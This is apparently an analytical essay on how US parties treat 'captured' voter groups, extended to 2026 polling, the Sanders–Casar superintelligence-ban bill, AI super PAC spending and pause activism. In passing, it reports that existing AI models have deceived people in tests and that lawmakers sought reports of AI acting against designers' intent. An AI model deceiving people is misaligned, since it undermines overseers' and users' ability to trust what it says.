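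Here *t* is the number of extra group members who turn out, *s* is the number of swing voters who switch to the rival because of the appeal, and *d* is the number of group members who would have switched without it. People who switch count twice because one party loses a vote and the other gains it.

Suppose a group has a million members. An appeal would bring out 30,000 more of them but drive away 20,000 swing voters. If no group member would ever vote for the other party, the appeal costs the party 10,000 votes of its lead, and its leaders will stay quiet. If 10,000 members would otherwise defect, the same appeal gains 10,000. The break-even point is 5,000 defectors, or half a percent of the group. (These numbers are invented.)

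Leaders can only guess at these numbers, and Frymer thinks prejudice has often influenced their guesses. The same pattern has appeared in both parties. Republicans could rely on Black voters from the Civil War until the 1930s, but did less and less for them. Democrats have been in that position since the 1960s.

#### The evidence from the Democrats

Frymer (2010), in *Obama and the Representation of Captured Groups*, extended the account to Barack Obama's first months in office. In 1988 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson ran for the Democratic nomination on a promise to mobilize the party's base. He won several southern primaries and Michigan, but only 14 percent of white primary voters supported him. Party strategists feared that being close to him would lose the party white working-class votes. In 1992 Bill Clinton used a meeting of Jackson's organization to criticize the rapper Sister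 Souljah for remarks about killing white people. Many observers took this as a signal to white moderates.

After the 2000 election, the presidency depended on a few hundred votes in Florida. Black residents reported that officials had wrongly turned them away or thrown out their ballots. Jackson, the NAACP and Al Gore's own campaign manager urged Gore to take up the issue. Gore never made it part of the dispute, even though those votes might have made him president. This is hard to explain as ordinary vote-seeking, which makes it one of Frymer's best examples.

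Frymer also thinks that silence about race shapes public opinion. Between 1984 and 2004, the share of white Americans who said the government should make no special effort to help Black people rose from a third to nearly two-thirds. He suggests that campaigns without discussion of race left people with an illusion of equality. But Democrats could equally have gone quiet because white voters had become less sympathetic.

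#### Objections to the theory

A group may be loyal to a party simply because it prefers what that party delivers. *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people get their way by comparing the opinions of 520,000 Americans on 134 policy proposals with what Congress did between 2006 and 2022. A respondent "won" when a policy they supported became law or one they opposed did not.

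White respondents won 49.6 percent of the time, and Black respondents' average was not detectably different, but the gap between them varied with party control. Black respondents won about 4 points more often than white respondents under Democratic presidents, a difference just short of statistical significance. They lost 7 to 9 points more often than white respondents when Republicans controlled the government. If the Democratic Party simply ignored Black voters, its victories should not make this much difference for them.

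However, the test covers only prominent proposals that Congress was already considering, so it does not address Frymer's main complaint, that parties keep a captured group's demands off the agenda altogether. Markarian and colleagues also found that senators represented Black constituents worse in states where white residents expressed more racial resentment. That fits Frymer's view that fear of a white backlash holds politicians back.

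Hajnal (2024) found in *The Party of the President and Well-Being by Race* that between 1947 and 2022, the median income of Black families, adjusted for inflation, grew by $1,005 a year under Democratic presidents and $335 under Republicans. From 1965, Black child poverty fell by about 1.7 points a year under Democrats and hardly changed under Republicans.

Democratic and Republican presidencies also differed in other ways, and the economy as a whole grew faster under Democrats. But the income gap between Black and white families narrowed by only $38 a year under Democratic presidents, while it widened by $545 a year under Republicans. The gap was about $37,000 in 2022, so closing it at the Democratic pace would take more than 900 years. A group can be much better off when its party wins and still have little power over what the party does.

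*Uneasy Alliances* also lists the Christian Right among the captured groups. That was a fair description in 1999, but Republican presidents later appointed the justices who overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Capture evidently doesn't last forever, and it doesn't rule out a large victory.

### How groups have regained leverage

Before the 1960s, Black voters could credibly threaten to leave the Democrats. Dwight Eisenhower won about 39 percent of their votes in 1956, and Richard Nixon about 32 percent in 1960. Both parties had something to gain from supporting civil rights, and majorities of both in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That year Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had opposed the act, and their share of the Black vote fell to about 6 percent. The threat to leave only partly explains the civil rights laws of the period, since mass protest was at its height and the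 Voting Rights Act passed a year after Black voters had abandoned the Republicans.

Leaving the Democratic Party may again be becoming a slightly more realistic option for Black voters. Their support for the party's presidential candidate reached a historic low in 2024, according to *Beyond the Bloc* (2025), though the share of Black voters with conservative views had not grown.

A group with no acceptable alternative in the general election can still decide a party's primary. Black Democrats have used the power over nominations that Bawn and colleagues describe. After losing the 1988 nomination, Jackson supported Michael Dukakis in return for rules that award delegates in proportion to votes. Frymer believes that without those rules Hillary Clinton would probably have beaten Obama in 2008.

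Joe Biden lost the first three contests of 2020 and badly needed to win South Carolina, where Black voters cast more than half the Democratic primary vote. Representative James Clyburn urged him to promise to appoint the first Black woman to the Supreme Court. Biden did so in a debate, Clyburn endorsed him the next day, and Biden won the state and then the nomination. He kept the promise in 2022 by appointing Ketanji Brown Jackson. But his party's voting rights bill failed in the Senate that year, because it needed 60 votes and Black voters' influence over the presidential nomination wasn't enough to secure them.

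Gay and lesbian Democrats also controlled money that the party wanted. They looked thoroughly captured in 2004, when eleven states voted to ban same-sex marriage. According to *The Electoral Capture of Gay and Lesbian Americans* (Smith 2007), the ban passed by a wider margin than the winning presidential candidate's in every one of those states except Utah. The national party accepted help from gay donors and campaign workers that year, but in 2009 it stayed out of a referendum that repealed same-sex marriage in Maine.

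The Advocate's *Gays vs. Democratic Party* (2010) describes a disagreement among activists about how to respond. Andrew Tobias, the party's treasurer, argued that progress would come faster if activists strengthened the administration. Others wanted a confrontation. Some called on donors to stop giving to the party, and protesters chained themselves to the White House fence.

In December 2010 Congress repealed the ban on openly gay people in the military, and in May 2012 Obama endorsed same-sex marriage. The Washington Post found that month that about one in six of his top fundraisers was gay. Public support for same-sex marriage had also grown, from 27 percent in 1996, according to Bishin and Smith, to about half by 2012. The donors deserve only part of the credit, because the endorsement risked far fewer swing voters than it would have in 2004.

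## Where the two US parties stand on AI and on a pause

At the end of 2026, neither major American party owned AI as an issue or had adopted the demand for a pause. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and were preparing a list of AI bills. A pause was not on the list, although two progressive lawmakers had proposed one in September. President Trump opposed mandatory rules for AI, but some Republicans wanted them.

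### Which party voters trust on AI

The table shows five national polls from 2026 that asked which party would handle AI better or which party people trusted more on it. The NBC News figures come from The Washington Times (2026), the Fox News figures from Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026), and the New York Times/Siena figures from Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). The other two rows come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026). The last column gives the share of uncommitted people the trailing party would need to win to tie.

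| Poll | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Named neither party | Share of them needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February 27–March 3 | 19% | 20% | 61% | 51% |
| Fox News | April 17–20 | 51% | 46% | 3% | more than all of them |
| New York Times/Siena | released September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac | released September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 72% |
| Navigator | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% | 60% |

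Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI, based on a survey of 1,074 likely voters between September 16 and 20.

Much of the disagreement between the polls probably comes from how easily people could avoid choosing a party. In the NBC poll, 33 percent said that neither party was good on AI and another 24 percent saw little difference between them. In the Fox News poll, almost everyone picked a side, and independents split 54 to 46, with none undecided. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which 13 percent did, and another 16 percent gave no opinion. People who have to choose on an unfamiliar subject tend to pick the party they already prefer, so respondents to the Fox News poll may have been as unsure as those in the NBC poll.

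Navigator, a polling project run by Democratic pollsters, compared Democrats with "Trump and Republicans". That wording brings in opinions of Trump, whose job approval in the Quinnipiac poll was 34 percent. Navigator also found that 44 percent of respondents trusted neither side or weren't sure on AI, compared with 26 percent on jobs and the economy and 20 percent on immigration.

Timing may also have mattered. The New York Times/Siena poll came out in mid-September, when the news was full of warnings that AI could be disastrous. Respondents in all three later surveys favored the Democrats, but each survey came from a different pollster and used a different question, so the results can't establish that opinion changed.

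The Democrats' lead on AI may also reflect little more than a good year for Democrats. In the Quinnipiac poll, they led by 13 points on AI and by 12 on which party should control the House. Comparing AI with the other issues in the poll is more informative. Of the seven issues, AI was the one on which each party had its lowest rating. On health care, which Democrats have owned for decades, they led 55 to 31, so Republicans would still trail if they won over every uncommitted voter. On AI, Democrats led 42 to 29, and winning over every uncommitted voter would put Republicans ahead, 58 to 42.

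The two September polls differ on whether AI is a strong or a weak issue for the Democrats. In the New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which they trailed, while they led by 7 to 10 points on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit. In the Quinnipiac poll, their lead on AI tied for second largest among the seven issues. If a party owned AI, its standing on the issue would not vary this much between polls.

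Views on this question differ sharply by age. Rothschild reports that Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters aged 18 to 29 but led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

Voters may be turning to the Democrats on AI mostly because they dislike what Trump has done with it. Navigator Research found that 52 percent disapproved of his handling of AI and 33 percent approved. If that is the reason, the Democrats have what Petrocik would call a lease on the issue, and they could lose it once they share responsibility for the results.

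*In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,247 adults conducted after the election. The survey compared Trump with congressional Democrats on six issues, and Democrats led on all six by 13 to 32 points, but AI was not among them. Fifty-five percent approved of Democratic leaders' policies and plans in general, which is only weak evidence about AI.

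Voters agree much more about regulation than about the parties. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Rasmussen Reports found that 64 percent thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61 percent in March, while 26 percent wanted to leave it to the free market. But someone can want stricter guardrails and still want development to continue, so neither majority counts as support for a pause.

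### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill that comes close to meeting the demand for a pause. Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organization of the party's left wing in Congress.

Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued federal safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

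Once the rules were in force, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Existing models have already deceived people in tests, so the department's interpretation of this clause could matter more than the definition of superintelligence.

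The pause would end when the department issued its rules, even if no one had shown that advanced AI was safe. An eager department might finish in months. A president who opposed the idea and never set up the department might prolong the pause.

The pause would also apply only in the United States, whereas under the proposed nuclear freeze both superpowers would have stopped together. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. He stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

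#### Who supports the bill

Roll Call and the Associated Press named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar when the bill appeared. Several employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself. But even some advocates of AI safety held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

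Progressives hoped the bill would become a test for candidates. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that they saw a ban on superintelligence as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. But the Democrats already positioning themselves on AI had chosen other policies. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

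These proposals all assume that AI needs more public control. But in September Rothschild described the Democrats as talking up the urgency of AI without a unified plan. The pause has the backing of a faction leader and a nationally known senator. The party's leaders would have to back it before anyone could call it adopted.

### What Democrats announced after the election

Two days after the election, Senator Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, said one of his priorities for 2027 would be to protect consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers. Other Democrats described plans for independent testing of AI models and clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

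The table compares these plans with the pause demand. It includes an idea from Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, and one from Casar.

| Plan | Who proposed it | What it would do to the development of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shield consumers from data centers' electricity costs | Schumer | Nothing directly, but it could make computing power more expensive |
| Have independent experts test leading models against safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan | Nothing, unless failing a test stopped a company from continuing |
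| Clarify when companies are liable for harm | Trahan | Nothing directly, but it would give companies a financial reason to be careful |
| Create an independent agency to police AI companies | El-Sayed, during his campaign | It depends on the agency's powers |
| Make AI executives testify under oath | Casar | Nothing directly, but it could build support for later limits |

None of these plans would halt development. Testing comes closest, because Congress could make passing the tests a condition for training the next model. But the tests as described would apply to models that companies had already built, whereas a pause would keep them from building more advanced ones. Even Casar, a sponsor of the pause, talked about hearings that week.

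Electricity costs are an attractive subject for Democrats because everyone wants to avoid higher power bills and because the subject connects AI to the cost of living, on which the Quinnipiac poll had Democrats ahead 49 to 36. A pause is neither a consensus goal nor connected to the cost of living. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of regulating AI "while also fostering innovation", which is hard to combine with a pause.

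Control of committees may still help pause advocates. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to explain their security practices and report cases in which their AI did things its designers did not intend. As committee chairs, these Democrats will be able to compel answers. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that hearings could help Congress prepare to act if AI caused serious harm.

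Trump can veto any bill, and Reuters said legislation faced steep odds. But Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought a law was more likely than most people expected. He said a crisis could overcome the president's opposition, and Democrats could try to attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Investors seemed to take the possibility seriously too. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly over fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly over doubts about the return on AI spending.

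### Trump and the Republicans

Trump's main argument against limits is that the United States is in a race with China. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win overall. He later held a summit with technology executives, where he argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. Three days after the midterms, he offered to work with states that wanted to "become RICH" by embracing AI.

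The race with China is probably the best issue for Trump to argue on. Balara reports that voters in the Fox News poll thought AI did more harm than good to privacy, jobs, the economy and daily life. Competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more voters thought it helped (38 percent) than hurt (32 percent). A domestic pause is also easiest to attack on this issue, because it would leave Chinese companies free to continue.

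Other Republicans have been willing to restrict AI companies. In July 2025 a Republican-controlled Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, joined a Democrat in proposing that developers submit their most advanced systems to the federal government for testing before release. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September 2026. Steinhauser, a Republican strategist before he led the Alliance for Secure AI, wrote in the conservative *Washington Examiner* that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, should reach an enforceable and verifiable deal to end their "reckless competition".

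A wider suspicion of technology also crosses party lines. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* noted that Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, and Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, agreed on little except keeping phones out of schools. But wanting some limits on technology companies is very different from wanting to stop their most advanced work. Hawley's bill, for example, is closer to Trahan's testing plan than to the Sanders–Casar pause.

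#### Republican voters

Republican voters like AI more than Democrats do. In the Fox News poll, 53 percent of Republicans had a favorable opinion of it, while 61 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of independents had an unfavorable one. A gap has also opened over OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gap for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, was only 1 point.

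Republican opinion seems unsettled, however. Navigator Research found Republicans split in September 2026, with 47 percent favorable to AI and 48 percent unfavorable. A month later they were favorable by 54 to 39, about where they had been the previous December. Some of this change may be noise from the small number of Republicans surveyed. It may also reflect the news, since AI leaders issued warnings in September and Trump's summit took place in the weeks that followed.

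Republican voters' views on AI are therefore not yet firm enough to prevent their party from changing its position. Even in October, nearly four in ten disliked AI. But a pause that became known mainly as Bernie Sanders's project would probably win less support from them than the same policy proposed by a Republican.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

AI companies and their investors spent money hoping to influence these elections. Reports often combined this spending with the cryptocurrency industry's, for a total of $250 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with results by November 4.

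Most of that money came from crypto super PACs, which spent $170.5 million across 100 seats, including $125.5 million to help Republicans (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Crypto groups also suffered the most expensive defeat, when Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio.

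Even the AI money came from two opposing camps:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money did not go to elections.

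Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, and that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

#### The primary in New York

More than a quarter of AI-related election spending went to one Democratic primary, for a House seat in New York City. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of spending in his favor range from about $15 million, counting only Public First, to $19 million, counting all the super PACs that favored AI safety.

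Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores, so the $8 million that Leading the Future spent did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat. A technology lobbyist told Fortune (2026) that Public First had wanted to show it could elect a champion of AI regulation.

Supporters of Bores thought the attacks had helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and ended within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be right, but Bores also had at least $15 million of help. After the result, a co-founder of Leading the Future promised to keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money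 finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Even though it wants light regulation, the group apparently saw little to gain from openly opposing guardrails.

#### The general election

After New York, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. The table shows four exceptions, using Sataua's figures.

| Race | Candidate with AI money | Source of the money | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
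| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that favors data centers | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

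Neither side of the AI debate was permanently committed to one party. In Florida, the network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat, while the network that wants stronger safeguards supported the Republican.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Public First's own candidate lost in Florida, and most Republicans whom either camp backed in close races also lost, on a bad night for their party. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

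Fairshake, the crypto industry's largest super PAC, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Winners tend to remember who helped them, and the network still had more than $20 million after the election, so the industry may gain access to lawmakers even if it can't defeat its critics.

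#### How much AI mattered to voters

The 2026 midterms were mainly about Trump, so the result was not an instruction from voters to pause AI. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that most voters in a nationwide survey appeared exhausted and exasperated by him. According to Edwards-Levy's *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (2026), Democrats won with a broad coalition that opposed Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most.

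Data centers affected votes more clearly than any other part of the AI debate. On election day, voters sided against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger about data centers had helped Democrats. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Advanced AI needs enormous computing power, so blocking enough data centers would slow its development. Lasher supports a moratorium on building them. Of the demands that have won votes, this is probably the closest to a pause, even if many people vote for it for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as electricity bills.

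## What a party home would give a demand to pause AI

Supporters of a pause have a bill, two well-known sponsors in Congress and a handful of small protest groups, but no major party has adopted their demand. The Democrats are more likely than the Republicans to do so, because both sponsors sit in the Democratic caucus and most of the groups that rally for a freeze are progressive. How much the party could do for the cause depends heavily on the Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027.

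### Legislative priority while Trump holds the veto

A win in Alaska gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to The National's *US midterms 2026* (2026). They had won at least 259 House seats by December 2, with three races undecided (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

The table shows how many Republican votes a pause bill would need at each stage. It assumes that every member votes and that Republicans win the three undecided races. The last column uses an invented rate of Democratic defection.

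| Stage | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes | Republicans needed if one Democrat in five votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 11 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 83 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 22 |

If every Democrat voted in favor, four Republican senators would be enough to end a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take a quarter of Republican senators and 18 percent of House Republicans. If a fifth of Democrats defected, an override would take about half the Republicans in each chamber.

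Judging by votes on the environment, a pause could lose several Senate votes to partisan conflict. If senators divided on it as they did on environmental bills in 2016, it would get about the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If they divided as they did in 2017, it would get 52 or 53.

Democrats could try to abolish the 60-vote rule, which would take 51 votes. But at least four members of their caucus publicly oppose that, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), and the leaders can lose only five votes. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029.

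Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, describes a narrower proposal from Democrat Jeff Merkley and retiring Republican Steve Daines to let bipartisan bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. The proposal itself needs 67 votes, but if it succeeded, a few Republican cosponsors would become much more valuable to a pause bill.

Adopting a pause would mainly move it up the Democrats' list of priorities. Schumer, who kept his post as Senate Democratic leader on December 1, offered his colleagues a 100-day plan that featured health care and tariffs. Sanders and El-Sayed, who both want much tighter control of AI companies, had backed his challenger, Chris Van Hollen.

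A higher place on the list would do little to raise the chance of a law before 2029. Democrats have already won control of Congress, which usually takes the longest of the steps in the earlier estimate. But the chance that Trump signs a pause is close to zero, and even a tenfold gain at another step wouldn't make up for that.

#### Hearings and must-pass bills

Committee chairs don't need the president's consent to hold hearings. Democrats already plan to question AI companies, and if the party adopted a pause, its chairs could also ask which systems it should cover, how inspectors would detect violations and what would have to happen before the pause ended. The Sanders–Casar bill leaves much of this to a department that doesn't exist yet.

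Bills that Congress must pass every year, such as the one authorizing defense programs, are riskier for a president to veto. But they still need 60 votes in the Senate, and they suit some demands better than others. In 1976 opponents of abortion used a spending bill to stop most federal funding of abortions, but abortion remained legal. A similar provision could bar federal agencies from buying or funding AI systems more powerful than those already in use, but companies could still develop them with private money.

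These smaller gains would matter most if AI caused a disaster. Green and Jennings found that once about a quarter of the public calls an issue the country's most important problem, governments deal with it whether or not they own it. Leaders of both parties would then want a bill quickly. A pause with a finished text, experienced sponsors and a record of hearings would be easier to pass in those weeks than one that existed only as a slogan. A party home could help prepare these in advance, although a few committed members from both parties could do much of that work too.

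### Which demand a party would take to voters

Many voters seem uneasy about the speed of AI development. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Reuters poll published that month, most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough, according to Claims Journal.

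The usual objection to strict rules is that China would pull ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. A 2025 survey by the same firm, Change Research, found that a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters would like both stricter rules and a lead over China, and opponents of a pause would remind them that they might have to give up the lead.

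None of these questions was about a halt, and "stricter rules" could mean anything from warning labels to a ban. Keeping AI safe remains a consensus issue, while whether to stop building it remains a position issue.

A party looking for votes would probably campaign on safety and treat the pause as something its activists want. This could earn it a reputation on AI without committing it to a pause. As Petrocik observed, most voters care more about whether a problem gets fixed than how.

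Data centers are easier to campaign on than either version. Axios reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who supports a moratorium on building them, held up jars of brown water at a congressional hearing. The water came from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data center. Advocates of a pause have nothing as concrete to show people, because the harm they fear most hasn't happened.

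In *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*, climate activist and writer Bill McKibben (2026) says he thinks Democrats should campaign on the larger danger anyway, and he sees a chance for some politician to take a career-defining stand. There is some evidence that voters would be receptive. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). But because the poll combined AI and data centers in one question, it doesn't show how many of these voters feared superintelligence and how many were angry about electricity bills.

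Until 2029, nearly every way to pass a law in Congress requires Republican votes, so uniting Democrats would not be worth losing Republicans who might otherwise have helped. If Democrats won the presidency in 2028, kept both chambers and abolished the filibuster, they could pass a pause alone, and their unity would then matter far more than Republican goodwill.

### The people and money behind a pause

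PauseAI, founded in 2023, organizes protests and has a separate American organization, PauseAI US. ControlAI, based in London, focuses on persuading lawmakers. A new American group, Irreplaceable, joined them in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

Protest turnout gives a rough idea of how many people such groups can bring out. The table draws on KQED, Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

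| Protest in 2026 | Organizer | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, September 17 | Stop the AI Race | about two dozen |
| San Francisco, October 20, part of a walkout in 50 cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | about two dozen |
| London, November 21 | PauseAI | "hundreds" (Anadolu) or around 1,000 (Mills) |
| London, December 5 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK | hundreds |

If all 50 walkout sites had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the national total would have been about 1,200. The nuclear freeze rally of 1982 drew close to a million. The comparison is a little unfair, because the freeze campaign was two years old by then and Irreplaceable was about two months old. The largest of the four protests also took place in Britain, so it could not impress an American party.

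Irreplaceable's allies may help it more than its own turnout does. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. The nurses' union already has standing among Democrats. Civil rights advocates entered the Democratic Party partly through labor, and advocates of a pause could do the same. But a partner with other priorities in Congress may use its influence on those first.

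If the Democrats adopted the demand, groups calling for a pause would probably gain volunteers, publicity and donors who dislike Trump. Environmental groups typically raise 10 to 30 percent more when the opposing party holds the presidency, and a pause movement that joined the Democratic coalition could get a similar increase until 2029.

The risk of a party home comes after the party wins. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to build a movement that is "too big to ignore" by 2029 and then push a new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days. If the new president is a Democrat, a movement full of Democrats is most likely to shrink at that point. The antiwar movement lost much of its money and most of its crowds within a year of Obama's inauguration. Irreplaceable would need members willing to protest against a president they had just helped elect.

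#### Donors a party might lose

Some political groups that favor AI safety have a lot of money, but few are asking for a pause. In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the industry's influence on elections, had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. The industry-aligned Leading the Future had more than $100 million. But Gage found that by November 6, super PACs that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry on populist grounds had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by industry-aligned super PACs.

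Much of that $44.4 million might not be available to a party that wanted a pause. Dario Amodei, one of Public First's donors, has called for slowing the pace at which AI models improve, but a full pause would stop the main work of the company he runs, at least until new rules were in place. A party that demanded a pause could therefore lose donors on both sides of the fight over AI regulation.

The loss would be larger for Republicans. A coalition letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, described Leading the Future's funders as Trump's biggest backers and urged Democrats to disavow the network's support. That request had a practical purpose because Leading the Future also helps Democrats. In May it endorsed Representatives Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop: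 Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). The industry evidently tolerates some Democrats who want rules, but it would have more reason to fight those who wanted to shut down its research.

Sanders has asked Democrats to turn down super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI. Candidates in close races may find this easier than it sounds, because the AI super PACs mostly avoided those races in the 2026 general election.

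The industry's critics have started making threats too. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations, as Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. By Gage's count, Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed 11 candidates in 2026, and all of them lost. A group can build such a record by opposing candidates who are already likely to lose, much as Fairshake won most of its races by backing favorites. And Guardrails Action's demand was for safety regulations, so a candidate could meet it and still oppose a pause.

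### What sets a pause apart from earlier causes

#### A deadline

Opponents of abortion waited 42 years for their main gain from the Republicans. Advocates of a pause don't think they have that long. One of the London marchers told Anadolu that AI might reach human level and then go far beyond it within a year or two. Irreplaceable's plan allows more time, calling for binding rules by January 1, 2030.

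How much a delay matters depends on how soon the danger is likely to arrive. Suppose, as an illustration, that developers have a 20 percent chance each year of building the kind of system a pause was meant to prevent. A law that takes effect in *n* years then has a 0.8ⁿ chance of arriving in time. That chance is 51 percent for a law three years away and less than one in 10,000 for a law 42 years away.

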